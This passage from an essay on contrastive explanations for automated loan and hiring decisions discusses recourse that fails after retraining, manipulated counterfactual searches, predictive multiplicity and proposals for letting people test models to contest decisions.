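The lender refuses him again. Even if he has turned 36 in the meantime, he scores only 2.66. Advice that aims for the nearest approved record is especially fragile because it leaves people right at the threshold.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining a model invalidated earlier advice. Sometimes the new data came from a later period or another place. But advice could fail even when developers retrained on the same data, because training involves some randomness.

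The lender could guard against this by building a margin into its advice. If it had told the man to reduce his debts to 6,000 euros, he would have passed under both models, but he would have had to pay off another 1,000 euros. Researchers have designed searches that look for advice likely to remain valid if the model changes by a certain amount, but nobody knows in advance how much it will change. Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its advice until a fixed date. The applicant would then not have to pay off the extra debt, and the lender would bear the risk that the old model was wrong.

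### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

A model may also change because people followed the advice. König and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to choose which programmers to interview. The model favours people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of already knowing how. Applicants can use software to generate this activity, which makes them look like better programmers without improving their skills.

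To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company interviews anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 50%. At first, 75 of the 100 applicants with high GitHub activity are qualified, compared with 15 of the 100 with low activity. The company rejects the low-activity group and advises them to be more active on GitHub.

| | People with high activity | Qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
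| Before the advice | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| All 100 rejected applicants fake their activity | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| They learn to program instead, and 60 are now qualified | 200 | 135 | 67.5% |

In the second row, a model retrained on the new data would reject everyone with high activity. The applicants who were originally rejected would have gained nothing, and the 75 qualified people who were active from the start would lose their interviews too. In the third row, the company would still interview everyone, because the advice changed both the model's prediction and the outcome it predicts.

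König and colleagues prove that advice can undermine itself in this way if it tells people to change an *effect* of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Ordinary contrastive explanations may do this because they are based only on the model's output. Karimi and colleagues' causal method may do it too, because it accounts for how features affect one another but is still designed to get a better prediction. Improvement-focused causal recourse recommends only changes that are likely to make the person qualified.

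The researchers compared the methods on artificial data and on college admissions data. They retrained each model on data, a third of which described people after they had followed the advice. On the admissions data, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% with the first two methods, but not with the third. These results show how badly advice can fail but not how often, because the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes.

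Even advice to change a cause is not always safe. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The model rejects applicants without a degree only if they also show little sign of working independently, and just 18% of those it rejects would be qualified after taking a degree. If enough of them took one, a retrained model would start rejecting people with degrees. König and colleagues identify conditions under which this cannot happen, but a developer has to know which features are causes to check those conditions or to use the third method.

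### When many people reach the threshold

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that advice can make a model less accurate even without retraining. For example, a bank might lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance, ten of whom would have repaid. It then tells all 100 how to reach the threshold, and they follow the advice.

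If the changes really improve their finances, each now has a 50% chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 50 of them. If the changes improve only their records, it is wrong about 90 of them. Fokkema and colleagues prove that when the original model is the most accurate one possible, advice that takes people to the threshold always increases the number of errors, because the threshold is where its predictions are least certain. Errors also rose in a large majority of their experiments on artificial and real data.

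They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that the whole approach needs rethinking. But their measure counts refusing someone who would have repaid as just as bad as lending to someone who defaults. In the case where finances really improve, 50 people now get a loan and repay it, when nobody did before. Many lenders also require more than a 50% chance of repayment. If a bank accepts a default risk of up to 20%, 80 of every 100 people who genuinely reach its threshold will repay. The theorem is a stronger argument against advice that improves only the record, and against aiming for the bare minimum, than against recourse in general.

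A lender that expects people to follow its advice may also raise its threshold in advance. Suppose the lender in the loan example knows that applicants can add up to 0.3 points to their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. It could raise the threshold from 2.7 to 3.0. Applicants who scored between 2.7 and 3.0 would then have to make changes to get a loan they would previously have got without them. Those below 2.7 would still fall short, so the same people would get loans as before. Fokkema and colleagues prove that lenders have an incentive to do this. They find an advantage to recourse in only one case: when the changes improve people's chances of repaying, a lender that plans ahead can reduce its errors.

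### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can usually choose from many true explanations and give the one that suits it best. A model with 20 features has 1,350 combinations of one to three features, and many of these combinations may allow a change that leads to an approval. A lender that sells debt consolidation could favour explanations about debts. Entering the altered record into the model would not expose this preference, because the model would approve the record.

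In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue against relying on post-hoc explanations in general when the company giving them and the person receiving them have opposing interests. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings and the model, and there is no single correct explanation to compare its explanation with. They also argue that an auditor with enough access to check the explanations would do better to examine the model directly. This argument is persuasive in the case of auditors, but applicants rarely have that access, and a selective explanation may still tell them something they can use.

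A lender could go further and train the model so that the search itself gives misleading results. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploit the fact that step-by-step searches can get stuck far from the nearest approved record. They train a model to meet several goals at once:

1. Its predictions remain accurate.
2. For ordinary records, the search recommends changes of similar size to a protected group and to everyone else, so the model looks fair to an auditor.
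3. If someone makes a small, secret alteration to the record of a person outside the protected group, the search finds a much easier change.

For example, the search might find that two refused customers each need to pay off 10,000 euros. If the lender then adds three euros to the favoured customer's loan amount, the search finds that paying off 500 euros is enough for that customer. In experiments on loan and crime data, the secret alteration made the recommended changes up to 20 times easier for some groups.

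An exact search defeats this trick. If the altered application is 3 euros from the original and 500 euros from an approved record, that record is at most 503 euros from the original. A solver would find it, or a closer one, with or without the secret alteration. When an exact search is too slow, as it can be for large neural networks, an auditor could start an ordinary search from many points and slightly alter the records to see whether the advice changes sharply.

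A lender that uses an exact search can still choose a convenient distance measure or declare awkward features unchangeable. A regulator could require lenders to fix these settings before they see any applications and to use the same settings for everyone. It could also compare explanations across thousands of customers to find patterns that an applicant could not discover from her own letter. If age often changes the model's decisions but never appears in the letters, the regulator would have grounds to ask why.

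## Can a contrastive explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An applicant who believes that a bank has misjudged her needs evidence that will make it reverse its refusal, rather than advice on what to change. Wachter and colleagues hoped that contrastive explanations would supply some of this evidence. In their example, someone learns that she was refused because of her low income, and objects that the bank's information about her finances is inaccurate or incomplete. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of entries about one person, so it helps to know which ones affected the decision.

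A contrastive explanation might expose a mistake by itself. If it showed that a bank rejected an applicant but would have approved a *larger* loan, most people would suspect a fault in the model. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe that people usually rely on intuition to judge from a model's description whether it is justified. They find this unsatisfying because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. A strange pattern may therefore be a mistake or a discovery. They recommend asking how the developers built the model as well as how it works.

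In a paper from May 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues instead assume that the applicant's intuition is correct and work out what it would prove.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its decision is *wrong about the person* if it refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who defaults. Since nobody can know this in advance, the bank has to rely on probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x will repay, and let τ (tau) be the bank's threshold. The right decision given the person's features is then:

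approve if p(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse

A decision is *wrong given the features* if it differs from this one. The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate of it and its own record of the person's features, and both may contain errors.

A decision can be right given a person's features but wrong about that person. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 100 people with identical records apply, of whom 70 would repay. The bank is right to refuse all of them given their features, because each has a 70% chance of repaying, but 70 of them would have repaid.

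Both definitions hold the bank to its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside the objections that 80% is too strict or that a bank should not consider age. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a bank will find it hard to reject a standard it chose.

### What a clash with intuition proves

Suppose a contrastive explanation reveals that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant. She might argue as follows:

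1. The model refuses me and approves a nearly identical record.
2. People who are so similar should receive the same decision.
3. Therefore, at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

This is valid, but she needs to show that the wrong decision is *hers*. The other decision could be the wrong one, in which case the bank should have refused both.

Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial example. Each applicant has one feature, a number x between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the bank requires a probability above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this probability as 2x for people below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people in the middle and refuses those at both ends.

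| Applicant | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision given the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| C | 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| D | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

(The paper compares A with someone at 0.25, which is exactly on the model's threshold, so the table uses 0.26. C and D are additions.)

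A can complain that the bank approves B, who is only 0.06 away, and D can make the same complaint about C. Only D has a good case, but the similarity of the records in each pair does not show this.

The researchers also trained a decision tree on real German credit data, with no limit on its depth, and looked for the refused applicant with the closest contrastive example. This person had asked for 1,344 marks and would have been approved for 1,382. The result seems absurd, because such a small difference should not matter and a larger loan should not be easier to get. But the right decision might have been to refuse both amounts. The example also does not show how often a well-built model behaves like this, because the tree was a poor one. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

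The second step of the argument can fail too. Any lender with a threshold has to treat some nearly identical people differently. Sometimes a small difference matters for a good reason, as when one applicant is 17 and another is 18 and only the older one can legally take out a loan.

Feature scores, such as those from LIME, are even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. In the artificial example, the model's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the true probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7. An applicant in this range could show that the model's estimates move in the wrong direction, even though the bank is right to approve everyone in the range. Most models make errors somewhere near most people, so finding one is a reason to examine the decision more closely but not to reverse it.

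### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models disagree about the same person. A developer makes many choices during training, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers the program starts from. Other choices would have produced a different but equally accurate model.

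Suppose a bank trains 100 models in this way, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If the right decision given her features is a refusal, 30 models are wrong. If it is an approval, 70 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her. In general:

chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This holds only if the bank's record of her is accurate. It is relevant to the bank's own model only if the bank has no good reason to think that model is better than the others.

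The result does not justify reversing every such refusal. The smaller share is 30% whether 70 of the models refuse her or only 30 do, so an applicant also needs to know which decision most of the models give. If 70 refuse her, most of the evidence supports the refusal. If only 30 do, she was unlucky that the bank used an unusual model, and the bank should have to explain why it prefers that one. Even a large majority is not proof, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia data.

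A rule that the bank must approve anyone whom *some* model approves would be unworkable. The more models the bank trained, the more refusals it would have to reverse, until its threshold hardly mattered.

The right response also depends on why the models disagree. If they all put her chance of repaying between 79% and 81%, on either side of the bank's threshold, then all of them rate her as a borderline applicant, and the bank could offer her a smaller loan. If their estimates range from 55% to 95%, the data provide little information about people like her, and the bank should ask for more before it decides. Disagreement is therefore a strong reason to review the decision. It is a reason to reverse the decision when most of the models approve her and the bank cannot defend its choice of model.

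Banks would also need rules for choosing the comparison models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models selected at random, without regard to the person's features, which would stop a bank from picking models that agree with its own. The rules would also need to address the number of models, since small sets understate disagreement. If half of all suitable models would approve someone and a bank trains only two, the two will agree half the time, and the bank will then report no disagreement.

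### Incorrect data and missing facts

Incorrect data can provide a much more direct argument. Suppose the man in the loan example actually owes 7,000 euros, but his credit file still lists a 3,000-euro loan that he has repaid. Once he proves this and the lender corrects the entry, his score rises from 2.4 to the required 2.7. He now qualifies under the lender's own model, so the lender would have to argue that its model is unreliable to maintain the refusal.

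If the error were only 1,000 euros, his score would rise to 2.5 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data about them and run the model on a limited number of altered records ("what-if" access). He could then find out whether a correction would change the decision before spending weeks collecting proof.

The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model does not use. For example, a student whose work a program has flagged as cheating could produce handwritten notes, earlier drafts and the document's version history. An applicant with two late payments could show that her employer paid her late in both months and that she has since changed jobs. She could accept the model's prediction for people with her record but argue that it no longer holds once the bank knows more about her.

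This relies on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The paper supports it with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person, provided the probabilities are correct. But the proof works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying and the bank requires more than 80%. It lends to all of them and is wrong about the 30 who default. A new fact then splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank lends to the first group, five of whom default, and refuses the second, 75 of whom would have repaid, so it is now wrong about 80 people.

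More evidence still leaves the bank better off, even when it increases the number of mistakes. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and with those costs its losses fall from 120 to 95. Someone contesting a refusal will normally choose a fact that helps her, so the example does not weaken her case. But a bank that asked everyone for more information would refuse some people it would otherwise have approved.

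Missing facts are also harder to use than incorrect data. The bank has no model that includes the late wages, so the applicant must persuade someone that the late wages raise her chance of repaying enough to matter. The researchers expect a negotiation, and think decision-makers should be most willing to listen when the model is inaccurate or the case is uncertain.

### Which faults does a contrastive explanation expose?

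Huang and Grote (August 2026) start with a list of ways a decision can be faulty and ask whether a contrastive explanation would reveal each one. Their list includes discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

Contrastive explanations are strongest at showing discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed a candidate had he been white, the decision depended on his race, and that dependence makes it wrong. The candidate does not have to prove that he was the best applicant, or even that the model is inaccurate.

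Kenji still needs the right contrast. In one of their examples, the smallest change that would have got him hired is another year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even though a search for the nearest record would return the first. Some contrasts also require changing several characteristics at once. A rejected woman might have been hired if she were a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex were different. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

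Even the right contrast is sometimes not enough to show that a decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would then have had to connect his result to his disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that could help with this, but another candidate with the same result and explanation might not.

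A second fault is relying on a pattern that holds for most people but not for this person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun and would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation shows him that his diet mattered, and he knows enough about his illness to object that the pattern does not apply to him. His objection does not show that the prediction is false, however. Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so his doctor might agree with the prediction for that reason.

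Contrastive explanations are an inefficient way to reveal a third fault, incorrect data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the explanation named the ratio she needed, she would notice the error, because she could work out that hers was already low enough. If it mentioned her savings instead, she would not discover the error. Showing her the bank's record would be easier and more reliable.

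### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote conclude that no procedure can pick the one explanation that every person needs, so people should be able to choose some of the changes to test themselves. Each person could test only a limited number, to reduce the risks to privacy and trade secrets. People would therefore need to choose well, but they may not know which of their circumstances are relevant. A patient with an unexplained headache knows her own habits better than anyone, but she may need a doctor's questions to identify the one that matters. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, therefore suggest providing case workers to help people plan their tests. The organisation could also publish a summary of the features that matter most on average.

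*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, March 2026) proposed a more detailed version as a legal right. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered inputs and see a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking for each. Regulators would define standard tests for characteristics such as race and age, which would use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries. A person would have grounds for an appeal if, for example, a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would then have to justify the difference.

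This shift in the burden of proof avoids the main problem with intuition. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 with a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This shows only that the two scores differ, and 0.71 could be the wrong one. But Maria does not have to prove which score is wrong, because the employer has to explain why the year should count.

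Her tests also show that a fair comparison is hard to make. Her CV mentions 25 years of experience, which almost nobody who graduated in 2011 has, so the program may never have learned to score that combination sensibly. If she reduced the experience to match, she would be testing two changes at once. In another test, she replaces the names of older programming tools with newer ones and scores 0.69, but an employer could reasonably reply that these are different skills. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should be irrelevant, and leaves the question to whoever hears the appeal.

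To support the proposal, Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the resolved cases, 93% of people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded (101 of 109), compared with 9% of those without it (1 of 11). Among those with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made no difference, as 94% succeeded whether they received the most detailed explanation or none.

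These figures cannot show that a right to run tests would help people win. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may lead to both access and victory. One person coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted plaintiffs as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A well-supported claim could therefore count as access to evidence. The totals are also inconsistent, since one table has 11 resolved cases without access and another has 13.

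### What the tests would cost

Stewart estimates the cost from a similar American right, under which people dispute about 8 million credit report entries a year at 5 to 10 dollars each, or 40 to 80 million dollars in total. But checking an entry is simpler than keeping old versions of a model, running tests on them and deciding whether a difference is justified.

Appeals could be a larger expense. According to Stewart, about 40% of altered inputs would lead to a review if the threshold were 10 percentile points, and about 8% if it were 20. The proposed threshold of 15 points lies between these, so someone who used all 50 queries would get between 4 and 20 results that justified an appeal. If these rates are realistic, almost everyone who used their full allowance could appeal, including people whom the organisation had judged correctly. Regulators would need to set stricter thresholds or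 limit appeals to the standard tests.

Huang and Grote do not estimate the cost of their version, and they leave open how much would be tolerable. Case workers would probably be the main expense. Huang and Grote also warn that people who learn how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, and that privileged people are best placed to do so.

Neither paper reports a trial. The closest precedent is fair housing testing, which has existed in the United States since 1968. Testers submit pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic such as race, and compare the responses. These comparisons can produce evidence of discrimination, but trained testers from civil rights organisations carry them out, not the people looking for a home. A company could program its software to detect a test and behave better during it, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart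 recommends unannounced tests by regulators, detailed logs, and penalties for treating tests differently from real applications.

### What background knowledge and questions can add

People challenging a decision need background knowledge for more than noticing that an explanation is odd. Yaojun needs it to see why a sensible pattern does not apply to him, and Maria needs it to construct a realistic comparison. Much of this knowledge concerns one person's life, so a developer cannot write it into a tool in advance. An interactive tool lets the person use that knowledge, and also makes it harder for a lender to offer only convenient explanations, because an applicant can ask about her age or a disputed debt even if the lender would not have mentioned it.

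However, querying the same model further cannot show that the model is right. A tool such as REASONX could show an applicant that the lender's model refuses everyone aged 35 or under with her income and debts. This would be useful evidence of age discrimination. But she would need data on outcomes to learn how many of those people would have repaid, and other models to learn whether an equally accurate one would have approved her. Proof that a debt is not hers has to come from a bank statement or a credit bureau.

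She also needs to know which part of the decision to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, an October 2026 comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, gives the example of a job applicant with four recorded months of relevant experience when the employer requires twelve. The applicant could dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew. TheSTATEMENT "We considered your employment information" would support none of these challenges, but a contrastive explanation that mentions the twelve months would support all three.

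Finally, somebody must have the authority to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that a challenge under European law could lead to a new decision by a person who ignores the model, by a person who considers its output, or by the model itself, with or without someone checking the data first. If a loan officer ignores the model, showing where it went wrong will make little difference. If the bank runs the model again, correcting a debt figure can change the result, but showing that an employer paid wages late cannot if the model has no feature for that.
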